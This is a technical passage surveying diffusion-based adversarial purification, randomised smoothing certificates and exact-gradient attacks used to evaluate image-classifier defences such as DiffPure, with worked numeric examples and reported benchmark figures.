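The main part of a diffusion model is a denoiser D(y, σ), a network trained to recover a clean image x from a noisy copy y, which is made by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every value of x. If the training penalises squared error, the best possible output is E[x | y], the average of all the clean images that could have produced y, weighted by their probability given y.

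Let p_σ be the density of the noisy images, and let N(y; x, σ²) be the Gaussian density at y centred on x. Then

p_σ(y) = ∫ p(x) · N(y; x, σ²) dx

The derivative of N with respect to y is N multiplied by (x − y)/σ². Differentiating under the integral and dividing by p_σ(y) therefore gives

∇ log p_σ(y) = (E[x | y] − y) / σ² = (D(y, σ) − y) / σ²

By Tweedie's formula, the difference between the denoised image and the noisy one points in the direction where the density rises fastest. A purifier can therefore make an image more likely by repeatedly moving it part of the way towards the denoiser's output.

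A case with one-number "images" shows how this works. Suppose that the clean data consist of −0.2, which belongs to class A, and +0.2, which belongs to class B, and that both are equally common. The ideal denoiser is then

D(y, σ) = 0.2 · tanh(0.2y / σ²)

At a noise level of 0.1, the denoiser maps an input of 0.05 to 0.152. Applying it again gives 0.199, so repeated applications soon bring the input to the nearer peak.

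At a noise level of 0.4, however, the same input comes out as 0.0125, closer to the midpoint between the classes. Tweedie's formula gives the score of the blurred density p_σ, not of p, and in this example the two peaks of p_σ merge when σ reaches 0.2. Similarly, a denoiser for real images changes the image very little at a low noise level and may leave the perturbation in place. At a high noise level, it removes more of the perturbation but also removes details that distinguish the classes.

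### Score-Opt

DiffPure deals with this by adding noise once and then removing it in a fixed sequence of small steps. Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization*, replaced the sequence with an optimisation called ScoreOpt, or Score-Opt. It starts from the received image. At each iteration it draws a noise level σ at random from a low range, adds noise n to the current image, denoises the result in a single pass, and takes a gradient step to reduce

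‖D(x + σn, σ) − x‖²

If the denoiser's output is held fixed during the step, the gradient points from x towards that output. By Tweedie's formula, this is roughly the direction of increasing density.

Zhang and colleagues did not know p(x′ | x), so their first version left out the fidelity term and relied on starting at x′ to keep the result close to it. With enough iterations, accuracy fell considerably on both clean and attacked images, because the images drifted towards the peaks of the prior and gradually lost what made them recognisable.

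The second version added the usual penalty, λ‖x − x′‖². Clean accuracy stayed high, but robust accuracy dropped sharply, and the results depended heavily on λ. The penalty preserves the received image's perturbation along with its content, which is a basic problem with measuring fidelity pixel by pixel.

The third version compares the two images after denoising. Its extra term is

‖D(x + σn₁, σ) − D(x′ + σn₂, σ)‖²

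where n₁ and n₂ are separate draws of noise. If the denoiser removes most of the perturbation from x′, the comparison is mainly about content. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy now levelled off as the iterations continued instead of falling, and that the balance between the two terms mattered much less. They also proposed a faster variant that optimises the noisy image and denoises it once at the end of each round.

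### Likelihood maximisation

Chen and colleagues kept the idea of climbing the density but replaced the fidelity penalty with a hard limit. Their denoising network predicts the noise that someone added to an image, which is equivalent to predicting the clean image. The mean squared error of these predictions, averaged over noise levels, gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

log p(x) ≥ −E[ w · ‖predicted noise − actual noise‖² ] + C

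Here w is a weight that depends on the noise level and C is a small constant. Lowering the prediction error raises the bound. Likelihood maximisation lowers the error in five gradient steps, each with one random noise level and one random draw of noise. It uses momentum, so each step also continues in the direction of the earlier ones. After every step, it moves any pixel value that differs from the received image by more than η back to that limit.

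Chen and colleagues set η to 8/255, the same as the attacker's ℓ∞ budget, so the purifier can always reach the original image, although it can end up 16/255 away if it moves in the wrong direction. They tested several values of η and found that robust accuracy rose and then fell as η increased. The purifier could not leave the region of adversarial examples when η was small, and they suggest that a large η could let it turn the image into a picture of another class.

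Ideally the purifier would increase the density of images of the correct class only, but the system doesn't yet know which class is correct. Chen and colleagues therefore increase the density of all clean images together. They argue that an adversarial example usually lies close to its original, so the nearest region of high density probably belongs to the correct class. All four methods depend on this assumption in some form.

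### AAOpt and a model of the attack

Gaussian noise is a poor description of an adversarial perturbation. An ℓ∞ attack such as PGD, for example, tends to push many pixel values all the way to the edge of the permitted band, in a pattern that depends on the image and the classifier. Wesego and Rooshenas (2025), in *Adversary Aware Optimization for Robust Defense*, replaced the Gaussian assumption with a learned model of such perturbations. Their method, AAOpt, minimises

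−log p(x) − λ · log p_pert(x − x′)

where p_pert is the density of adversarial residuals, the differences between attacked images and their originals. A candidate x now scores well if it looks like a clean image and if its difference from the received image looks like something an attacker would add.

The second term works much like the first. AAOpt adds noise to the current residual x − x′ and passes the result to a second network, trained to predict the noise in noisy adversarial residuals. The difference between the predicted and the actual noise gives the direction of the correction. At each step, AAOpt multiplies this correction by λ and adds it to the one from the image prior.

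The defender has to generate adversarial examples to train the second network, so the defence loses one of purification's original advantages, that it needs no knowledge of the attack. The classifier still needs no retraining, but the residual model may be less useful against attacks that leave different patterns from those in its training examples. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) give this dependence on known attacks as one reason for developing TARO.

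### TARO and two noise levels

TARO stands for Temporal Adversarial Rectification Optimization. The three earlier methods use one noise level at each step, while TARO uses several and combines the results. In the version with two levels, it denoises the current image once at a low noise level σ_f (fine) and once at a higher level σ_c (coarse), with a separate draw of noise for each:

u_f = D(x + σ_f n_f, σ_f)

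u_c = D(x + σ_c n_c, σ_c)

It then forms a target from the two denoised images and moves the current image towards it:

target = u_c + γ(u_f − u_c)

x ← x + 2α(target − x)

The second line is a plain gradient step of size α on ‖target − x‖², with the target held fixed. The procedure then repeats with new noise, for 20 steps in most of the CIFAR-10 experiments.

Wesego and Rooshenas reason that the coarse image has lost more of the perturbation but also some of the details that identify the class. The fine image keeps those details along with some of the perturbation. A value of γ between 0 and 1 would put the target between the two images. They set γ to 1.4, which puts the target beyond the fine image, at 1.4u_f − 0.4u_c.

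If we ignore the random draws in the one-number example, an input of 0.05 with noise levels of 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.152 from the fine denoiser and 0.049 from the coarse one. Their difference is 0.103, so the target is 0.049 + 1.4 × 0.103, or about 0.194. This is closer to the class B peak at 0.2 than either denoiser gets in one pass.

This extrapolation improves clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, TARO's clean accuracy was 82.28% at γ = 0.5, 91.46% at 1.0 and 93.09% at 1.5. But u_f − u_c contains both the restored detail and any perturbation that survived the fine denoiser, and γ multiplies them equally. Extrapolation also magnifies random errors. If the two denoisers make independent errors of equal size, the target's mean squared random error is 2.12 times that of one denoiser at γ = 1.4 (1.4² + 0.4²) and 13 times at γ = 3. To limit this, Wesego and Rooshenas include an optional penalty on disagreement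 between the two denoised images, which they found most useful against ℓ2 attacks.

The paper derives the method from a product of experts, which multiplies several densities together, each raised to a positive power. A γ above 1 gives the coarse density a negative power, so the product-of-experts argument no longer applies directly. The paper's alternative explanation treats the densities as roughly Gaussian near the image and requires the fine density to be more sharply peaked than the coarse one. This explanation is meant as a way of understanding the method, not as a guarantee of robustness.

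| Method | What keeps the result near the received image | Noise levels per step | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-Opt (third version) | Penalty on the distance between denoised images | One | None |
| Likelihood maximisation | Limit of 8/255 on the change to any value | One | None |
| AAOpt | Learned model of adversarial residuals | One | Residual model, trained on generated attacks |
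| TARO (two levels) | Starting point, number of steps and the fine denoiser | Two | None |

"None" here means no training beyond the diffusion model and the classifier. TARO's second noise level adds little to the running time. For five steps on a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, Wesego and Rooshenas measured 1.38 seconds for TARO, 1.16 for the basic Score-Opt, 1.05 for AAOpt, and 1.45 for TARO combined with AAOpt's residual model. High robust accuracy has been reported for all four methods, though under attacks of very different strength.

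### When climbing towards likelier images helps

The one-number example also shows where the extra robustness can come from. The clean data are still at −0.2 for class A and +0.2 for class B, but the classifier now has a badly placed threshold, answering B for any input above 0.15 and A otherwise. An attacker can change the answer for a clean B by lowering it by 0.05, but has to raise a clean A by more than 0.35.

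A purifier placed in front of the classifier, with no fidelity term, moves each input all the way to the nearer peak. Every input above 0 becomes 0.2, which the classifier labels B, and every input below 0 becomes −0.2, which it labels A. This raises class B's margin from 0.05 to 0.2 and lowers class A's from 0.35 to 0.2.

Whether this makes the system more robust depends on the attacker's budget. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 could previously change the answer for every B and can now change none. An attacker with a budget of 0.25 could previously change the answer for every B but no A, and can now change it for both. The purifier has in effect replaced the classifier's threshold with its own boundary, the point between the two peaks where the density is lowest.

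If the classifier's threshold had been at 0, both margins would already have been 0.2, and the purifier would have flattened the gradients without widening either margin. PGD would then fail, as it does against the rounding purifier, and an evaluator using a budget of 0.25 would record 100% robust accuracy when the true figure is zero.

Optimisation therefore helps only where the prior separates the classes better than the classifier does. This supports the practical argument for optimisation, since one good purifier could correct the badly placed boundaries of many classifiers without retraining them. It gives less support to the claim that no static model could do as well, because in this example a static classifier with its threshold at 0 has the same margins and needs no optimisation.

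Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that real diffusion models sometimes do separate the classes better. When they attacked DiffPure, their adversarial examples could not make the diffusion model produce an image of another class. The purified images still contained some of the perturbation, however, and the classifier got them wrong, so the researchers attributed most of the failures to the classifier. In terms of the example, the input stayed on the correct side of the prior's boundary but stopped short of the classifier's threshold.

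They also tried using the diffusion model itself as the classifier, choosing the class for which it predicts the added noise most accurately. An ideal diffusion model, which they could calculate exactly from the images in the dataset, had 100% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. But this ideal model is built from the test images and their labels as well as the training images, so its perfect score mainly shows that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are far apart compared with the attacker's budget. A diffusion model that they trained had only 35.94% robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, about half that of the adversarially trained network.

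Chen and colleagues attribute this gap to inaccurate densities, or to a loose bound on the likelihood, in the regions where adversarial examples lie. They introduced likelihood maximisation to move each input out of those regions before classifying it. But the same diffusion model determines how the input moves, so an attacker may be able to exploit the model's errors at this step too.

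## The case for randomness backed by proof

Supporters of provable defences, like the sceptics, don't trust failed attacks as evidence of robustness, so they ask for a proven lower bound on robust accuracy. For years such proofs worked only for small networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that nobody had scaled exact methods beyond networks of about 100,000 units, and that looser methods had not worked on a network large enough for ImageNet.

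Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier by taking a vote over many noisy copies of the input. The vote has a provable guarantee whatever the network is, so the method doesn't need to analyse the network. Two earlier teams had proved weaker guarantees for the method, and Cohen and colleagues proved the best possible one. EOT had already defeated several defences that used randomness only to confuse the attacker. Cohen and colleagues argue for using randomness where a theorem establishes how much protection it gives.

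### A vote over noisy copies

Take any classifier f, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class c for which P( f(x + n) = c ) is largest

where n is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every value of the image. Let pA be the probability of the winning class and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for x + δ whenever the ℓ2 length of δ is less than

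R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

R is the certified radius. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a Gaussian variable falls below its mean plus 1.28 standard deviations 90% of the time.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and f returns A on 90% of the noisy copies and B on the other 10%. Then R is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32. No perturbation shorter than that can change the answer, however the attacker finds it. The noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 14, more than 40 times the certified radius.

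To see why the guarantee holds, suppose there are only two classes. When the attacker shifts the image by δ, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The defender knows only that f classifies 90% of the original cloud as A, and has to work out the smallest share of the shifted cloud that such an f could classify as A.

The worst f places its B answers at points that are rare in the original cloud and common in the shifted one. Both clouds are Gaussian and equally wide, so the ratio between their densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with B on the far side. For B to cover 10% of the original cloud, the boundary has to be 1.28σ, or 0.32, from x. If the attacker moves the image 0.2 towards the boundary, f still labels about 68% of the copies A. A loses its majority only when the shift reaches 0.32.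 With more than two classes, the shift can lower A's share and raise B's at the same time, which is why the formula contains both probabilities.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius cannot be improved without further information about f. For any longer perturbation, there is a base classifier with the same pA and pB whose smoothed answer changes.

The proof assumes nothing about f, which may be random or have no usable gradients. Gradient masking therefore cannot inflate a certificate, because computing the certificate does not use gradients.

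### Turning the theorem into a score

No one can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They classify 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class, then another 100,000 to count how often that class appears. They compute a lower confidence limit for pA from the count and set pB to one minus that limit. If the limit is no higher than one half, the procedure abstains. They allow a 0.1% chance per image that the stated radius is too large.

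Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5, with 67% accuracy on clean images.

The number of copies limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the confidence limit for pA is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. With σ at 0.25, the largest certifiable radius is about 0.95. More noise raises this limit, but it also hides the details that f needs to recognise the image.

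### A purifier with a certificate

An ordinary classifier does badly on images with this much noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images. This rules out using an existing classifier as it stands. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) proposed putting a trained denoiser D in front of an existing classifier f, so that the base classifier computes f(D(x + n)). The theorem still applies because it covers any base classifier.

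This gives purification a provable form. The denoiser only has to help the classifier recognise noisy copies, and doesn't have to remove the attacker's perturbation. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) points out that the certified radius is essentially a function of accuracy under noise. In the example above, a denoiser that raised pA from 0.9 to 0.99 would increase the radius from 0.32 to 0.58. With a poor denoiser, the certified radius would be small but still valid.

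*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses publicly available diffusion models as the denoiser. The method adds Gaussian noise to each copy of the image, rescales it to match the diffusion model's noise schedule, runs the denoiser once and classifies the result. The table gives certified accuracies from the paper's comparison, with the best of three noise levels for each entry.

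| Method | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 1.0 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 43.0% | 22.0% | 49.0% | 12.0% |
| Purpose-built denoiser (*Denoised Smoothing*) | 41.0% | 19.0% | 33.0% | Not given |
| Best earlier method at each radius | 63.4% | 39.8% | 57.0% | 23.4% |
| Diffusion denoiser, existing classifier | 63.0% | 32.1% | 71.1% | 13.1% |
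| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier | 65.5% | 35.5% | Not given | Not given |

The fine-tuned version reached 79.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.25. The diffusion denoiser helps most at small radii. Carlini and colleagues claim the best ImageNet results up to a radius of 2, although one earlier method in their comparison did slightly better at 1.5 and 2, and much better at 3. They suspect that at high noise levels the denoiser generates content that wasn't in the original image, sometimes from the wrong class.

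The same problem led them to denoise in one pass. The usual procedure removes noise in many small steps but adds fresh noise at each one, which loses information about the original. The resulting pictures look sharper, but the classifier recognises them less often. A newer step-by-step method that adds no noise did better than the single pass. At a noise level of 0.5, it raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 64.0% to 73.0%, but needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per copy.

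Training the denoiser on a wide range of noise levels also improved accuracy. When Carlini and colleagues trained a denoiser only on noise of 0.5, the classifier was 60.1% accurate on its output at that level. Accuracy rose to 72.3% when the training covered the full range used for diffusion models.

Later papers keep the basic design. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) adapts the classifier to noise by fine-tuning a small part of it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the mismatch between denoised images and the classifier's training images.

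In principle, the theorem also covers the optimisers of the previous section, since a base classifier may contain any procedure, but certifying them would be slow. At the speed measured for five steps of TARO, purifying 100,000 noisy copies would take about 18 minutes for each image certified. None of the scores reported for those optimisers comes with such a certificate.

### Small radii, many copies and one norm

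The radii are small compared with those in the usual ℓ∞ tests. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount, an ℓ2 radius of 0.32 allows a change of only about 1.5/255 per value. Certifying the usual 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74. With σ at 0.25, the defender would need about 4 trillion noisy copies of the image, all given the same label. Raising σ to 1 lowers the required pA to about 96%, but at that noise level the existing classifier in Carlini and colleagues' experiments was right on only 49.5% of clean images.

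Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can tolerate more noise. An image 224 pixels wide stays recognisable at a noise level that makes one 56 pixels wide unrecognisable. However, changing every pixel by the same amount also produces a greater ℓ2 length in a larger image, so the ℓ∞ guarantee improves little.

A better reply is that certified accuracy is a minimum. No new attack can lower the 65.5% that Carlini and colleagues certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, but a stronger attack could lower the 84.77% that Chen and colleagues measured for adversarial training at the same radius. The gap between the two figures therefore combines any real difference in robustness with the amounts by which the proof underestimates it and the attack overestimates it.

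The second objection is computing time. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image on a graphics card of the time. Carlini and colleagues report that their CIFAR-10 system processes 825 images a second. At that speed, 100,000 copies of an image take about two minutes.

But a system in use doesn't have to certify every input. The developer can measure certified accuracy in advance and then predict with far fewer noisy copies of each input. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per prediction and was right 65% of the time. It abstained on 12% of images, compared with 4% when it used 1,000 copies and 1% when it used 10,000.

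An attacker can exploit these abstentions. In the earlier example, a perturbation of length 0.3 could reduce A's share of the vote to 53%. A would still be the correct winner, but 100 copies would usually be too few to confirm it, so the system would abstain. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the winner keeps a clear lead.

The last objection is that real attackers do not have to respect an ℓ2 limit. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel can produce a large ℓ2 change that nobody would notice, and an ℓ2 certificate does not protect against it. Other kinds of noise can give other guarantees. Earlier work used Laplace noise to obtain one for the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. Each guarantee still covers only the type of change it was proved for. Carlini and colleagues also considered only classification. *Beyond Classification* (2025) extends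 the evaluation to other tasks.

### Random purifiers without a proof

DiffPure looks much like denoised smoothing, but it draws random noise once and returns one answer instead of taking a vote over many draws. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, argue that this difference is crucial. Averaging over many draws can make a classifier's output change smoothly with its input, even though the output for any single draw may still change sharply.

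They tested this by revealing the noise to the attacker. Their purifier followed DiffPure's design but had a smaller diffusion model. It used random noise both to corrupt the image and at each step of the repair. The attack used exact gradients, 20 PGD steps and ten draws per step, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images. Without the purifier, the classifier had 0% robust accuracy.

| What the attacker knows about the noise | Robust accuracy |
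|---|---|
| Nothing about the draws used in the test | 47.27% |
| The noise added to the image | 45.41% |
| The noise used during the repair | 35.25% |
| All of it | 16.80% |

Almost two-thirds of the measured robustness disappeared when the attacker knew all the noise. A second purifier, which used noise only to corrupt the image, lost nearly all its robustness when the attacker knew that noise. Liu and colleagues conclude that these purifiers rely mainly on randomness to keep attackers from finding the best direction, and that they are often poor at removing perturbations.

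Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, obtained a similar result by fixing the random seed so that the purifier used the same noise during the attack and the test. On CIFAR-10, fixing the noise reduced accuracy under PGD from 71.9% to 23.7%. With varying noise, accuracy was 59.3% when the attack used EOT. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, accuracy fell from 63.7% under BPDA, or 59.0% with EOT, to 29.5% when the noise was fixed. The ImageNet attack only approximated the purifier's gradients, so even 29.5% may be too high.

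The two teams disagree about the source of the missing robustness. Liu and Wei attribute it to gradient masking. They regard EOT as a kind of transfer attack, because the attacker optimises against an average over draws and then faces a single new one. The perturbation found with EOT had a correlation of only 0.17 with the one found for the draw used in the test, compared with 0.08 between perturbations computed on two different fixed draws.

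Liu and colleagues think at least some of the effect is real. They gave the attacker a list of 128 possible sets of noise and averaged the gradients over all of them. The resulting perturbation raised the loss much less than one aimed at a single known set, which suggests that no single direction works against every set. However, this test used a single-step attack, and longer attacks do find better directions. With 200 steps and 20 sets of noise per step, accuracy against unknown noise fell from 47.27% to 41.02%.

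The 16.80% and 23.7% figures measure how much protection remains if the attacker learns the seed. They are not the robust accuracies of these systems in normal use, because the standard white-box assumption is that the attacker does not know future draws. Unpredictable noise can protect a system even when every draw is vulnerable to some perturbation, because the attacker has to choose one perturbation before seeing the draw. This protection weakens if the attacker can try again. If a perturbation fools the system on half of all draws, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is only about one in a thousand.

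Smoothing also needs fresh noise, since its confidence limits assume that the input does not depend on the noise draws. But its theorem covers the best possible perturbation against the whole noise distribution, so the developer doesn't have to guess whether EOT came close to finding that perturbation.

Adding more randomness to a purifier makes its score harder to interpret. When Liu and colleagues added an extra random correction to DiffPure's repair steps, robust accuracy under the same ten-draw attack rose from 55.96% to 59.77%, while clean accuracy fell from 89.26% to 85.25%. They had expected the extra randomness to help by making the attacker's gradients more variable, so the higher score may reflect a less accurate attack as much as a more robust system. They improved the purifier more directly by training the smaller diffusion model on adversarial perturbations, which raised accuracy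 from 47.27% to 51.46% and also improved it when the attacker knew the noise.

Liu and Wei looked for the source of the robustness that remains when the noise is fixed. With fixed noise, the purifier moved all the images in a small neighbourhood in nearly the same direction and drew them closer together, shrinking a neighbourhood with a radius of about 1.00 to 0.24. The robustness did not come from bringing attacked images closer to the originals, since on CIFAR-10 purification increased the average ℓ2 distance from the clean image from 1.08 to 3.64.

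This compression reduces the attacker's effective budget. Liu and Wei measured how much three purifiers shrank random perturbations, then predicted robust accuracy from the smallest perturbation that fooled the bare classifier on each image.

| Purifier, by where it uses noise | Size of a perturbation afterwards | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy under attack, noise fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption only | 28% | 10.6% | 10.9% |
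| Corruption and repair | 23% | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Repair only | 20% | 40.9% | 34.9% |

The predictions have the right order but are too high for the two stronger purifiers. One likely reason is that they use the average compression over random directions, whereas an attacker can choose a direction that the purifier compresses less. In Liu and Wei's analysis, a diffusion model strongly shrinks changes that make an image look unnatural but largely preserves changes of the kind that distinguish one natural image from another, so the less compressed directions are likely to be of the second kind.

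## What exact gradients did to diffusion purification

A white-box attack needs the gradient of the whole purifier, but the first evaluations of diffusion purifiers used only an approximation. In one common setting, DiffPure's published robust accuracy fell from 70.64% in 2022 to 42.75% in 2026, although the defence had not changed.

### How DiffPure changes an image

DiffPure first takes the image x to a chosen noise level t in a single jump:

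xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · n

Here n is Gaussian noise with variance 1, and ᾱₜ falls from 1 at t = 0 to nearly 0 at t = 1,000, where almost nothing of the image is left. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure stops at t = 100. With the usual noise schedule, ᾱₜ is then about 0.90, so the image keeps 95% of its contrast and gains noise with a standard deviation of 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1. That is about 40 of the 255 colour steps, or five times the largest change an attacker can make to a pixel value with a budget of 8/255.

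DiffPure then works its way back to t = 0 in 100 steps:

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · ( xₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t) ) + σₜz

The network ε_θ estimates the noise in xₜ, αₜ is the ratio of ᾱₜ to ᾱₜ₋₁, and z is fresh noise scaled by σₜ. Each step removes some of the estimated noise and adds a little new noise.

A higher t hides more of the perturbation but also more of the picture. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) measured this trade-off with a version that denoises in five steps. Raising t from 100 to 150 increased robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89%.

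### Substitutes for the exact gradient

To compute a gradient, software normally stores the intermediate results of every layer. DiffPure runs a deep network 100 times in sequence, which amounts to thousands of layers, and memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Kang, Song and Li (2023) found in *DiffAttack* that an earlier attack that stored all of these results could not reach 30 steps on a professional graphics card with 16 images at a time.

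The DiffPure paper used the adjoint method instead. This method treats denoising as a continuous process described by a stochastic differential equation. The gradient follows its own equation, which the attacker solves backwards from the purified image, reconstructing the intermediate images instead of storing them. The result is exact in theory, but a computer solves both equations in finite steps, so the reconstructed images can drift from the ones the purifier produced.

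Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, checked the adjoint method on a smaller defence for which they could also compute the exact gradient. This defence, a model-adaptation method, passes an image's features through a layer defined by a differential equation. Without the layer, the classifier kept 53.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. With it, accuracy was 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients and 49.28% when it used exact ones, so the defence had seemed to help only because the adjoint gradients were inaccurate.

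To attack DiffPure, Lee and Kim proposed a surrogate process that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, longer steps, so that the attacker can differentiate through it within the available memory. The resulting gradient is exact for the surrogate but only approximates the gradient of the full purifier.

BPDA with the identity function as its stand-in for the purifier needs the least memory, but Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, list it as ineffective against diffusion purifiers. To see why, suppose an image has only two values. The classifier's loss rises by 3 per unit of the first and 1 per unit of the second, while the purifier shrinks a change in the first to 5% of its size and a change in the second to 80%. The true gradient is (0.15, 0.8), but BPDA uses (3, 1). For a small step of fixed ℓ2 length, BPDA raises the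 loss by only about half as much as it could, because most of the step goes into a change that the purifier mostly removes. A real purifier also mixes pixels together, so BPDA can get the sign of a gradient component wrong, which matters for ℓ∞ attacks because they use only the signs.

### The same purifier under stronger attacks

Du, Hill and Cai later used exact gradients to attack the original 100-step DiffPure in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026). The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with DiffPure in front of the same type of classifier (WideResNet-28-10).

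| Evaluation | How the attack obtained its gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure's developers, 2022 | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Surrogate process | 46.84% |
| Kang and colleagues, 2023 | Segment by segment, with an extra loss | 46.88% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026, one purification per image | Exact | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026, average of fifty purifications | Exact | 42.75% |

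Most of the fall in DiffPure's accuracy under attack came from abandoning the adjoint method. In Lee and Kim's tests, accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 81.45% under BPDA, but 46.84% under the surrogate attack. The choice of search also mattered. Accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, almost 17 points higher than under PGD with gradients averaged over random draws. AutoAttack's developers had tuned it for static models.

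Kang and colleagues worried that the gradient of the classifier's loss would vanish as it passed back through thousands of layers, so they added a second loss at intermediate steps. It measures the distance between the noisy image, as noise is added up to t = 100, and the partly denoised image at the same noise level. By increasing this distance, the attacker pushes the purifier towards reconstructing the wrong picture.

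The close match between 46.84% and 46.88% is partly luck. All six of DiffAttack's CIFAR-10 results for this kind of purifier are multiples of 1/64, which suggests samples of about 64 images and a margin of error of around 12 points either way. Du and colleagues used 510 images, which gives a margin of about 4 points.

Li and colleagues ran a better check, using exact gradients against DiffPure. They measured 45.83% robust accuracy, apparently with a larger classifier for which DiffPure's developers had reported 71.29%. Each attack ran for 200 steps and averaged 20 random draws per step, which took 400,000 runs of the denoiser per image. Doubling the draws gave 45.64% and doubling the steps gave 46.16%, so the attack seems to have roughly converged. Chen and colleagues had also computed full gradients through DiffPure in 2023 but measured 53.52%, a higher figure that Li and colleagues attribute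 to too few steps or draws.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the long chain contributes to robustness. They replaced DiffPure's denoising procedure with one that adds no fresh noise and can take much longer steps. This version had 41.21% robust accuracy with 100 steps and 41.41% with one, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.50% to 91.80%. The other 99 steps therefore greatly increased the computation needed to attack this version without making it more robust.

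A popular variant of DiffPure, which guides each denoising step towards the received image to preserve more of the content, did worse. Its developers had relied on BPDA. Lee and Kim list its robust accuracy as 75.59% under BPDA but 24.06% under their surrogate attack, and Li and colleagues independently measured 22.07%. The guidance probably restores some of the perturbation along with the content, much as Zhang and colleagues' pixel-by-pixel penalty did in Score-Opt.

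### Recomputing instead of storing

The exact attacks rely on gradient checkpointing, a general technique for training deep networks that trades computing time for memory. The attacker first runs the purifier forwards and saves only the image xₜ and the noise zₜ at each step, discarding everything the network computed in between. Writing D for one denoising step and L for the attacker's loss, the chain rule gives

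∂L/∂xₜ = ∂L/∂xₜ₋₁ · ∂D(xₜ, zₜ)/∂xₜ

The attacker works backwards from the purified image, rerunning each step from its saved input xₜ and noise zₜ, this time keeping the network's intermediate results. Reusing the saved noise makes the rerun reproduce the original step exactly. The attacker uses the intermediate results to convert the gradient at the step's output into the gradient at its input, then deletes those results and moves on to the previous step.

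The graphics card therefore holds the intermediate results of only one step at a time, however many steps the purifier has. The list of saved images grows with the number of steps, but a CIFAR-10 image is only 3,072 numbers. The images and noise for 100 steps take up about 2.5 megabytes, and Du and colleagues keep them in the computer's ordinary memory. They found that the gradients matched those from standard backpropagation to about six decimal places. Running each step twice roughly doubled the time.

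Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues had already used checkpointing against DiffPure before Du and colleagues presented it as their central insight. Kang and colleagues also describe a scheme that recomputes one segment at a time. Du and colleagues argue, from the published DiffAttack code, that the version for DiffPure still used adjoint gradients, which would explain why their own attack was stronger.

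The memory saving matters most for purifiers with even longer chains. Du and colleagues tested one that takes 1,500 small steps to lower an "energy", a number that a network assigns to each image and that is low for natural images. Ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory beyond 150 steps. Robust accuracy was 6.08% with exact gradients, compared with 49.80% under BPDA.

However, the 6.08% is for a modified purifier, whose network Du and colleagues retrained with smooth curves in place of straight-line pieces. Each purification step follows the gradient of the energy, so differentiating a step requires the energy's second derivatives. These are zero in the original network because it is made of straight-line pieces, so its exact gradient is the same as BPDA's. The original still scores 53.5% under BPDA. An attacker cannot use exact gradients to expose a defence that masks them in this way,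 and a natural next test would be to use the smooth version's gradients against the original.

### Counting a lucky draw as a success

Approximate gradients make a purifier look more robust than it is, but some tests have made purifiers look less robust than they are. Suppose a system with a randomised purifier misclassifies an image on 5% of draws. An attacker who checks one draw after each of 100 steps, and stops at the first error, will record a success 99.4% of the time. Yet if someone submits the resulting image once, the system will probably classify it correctly.

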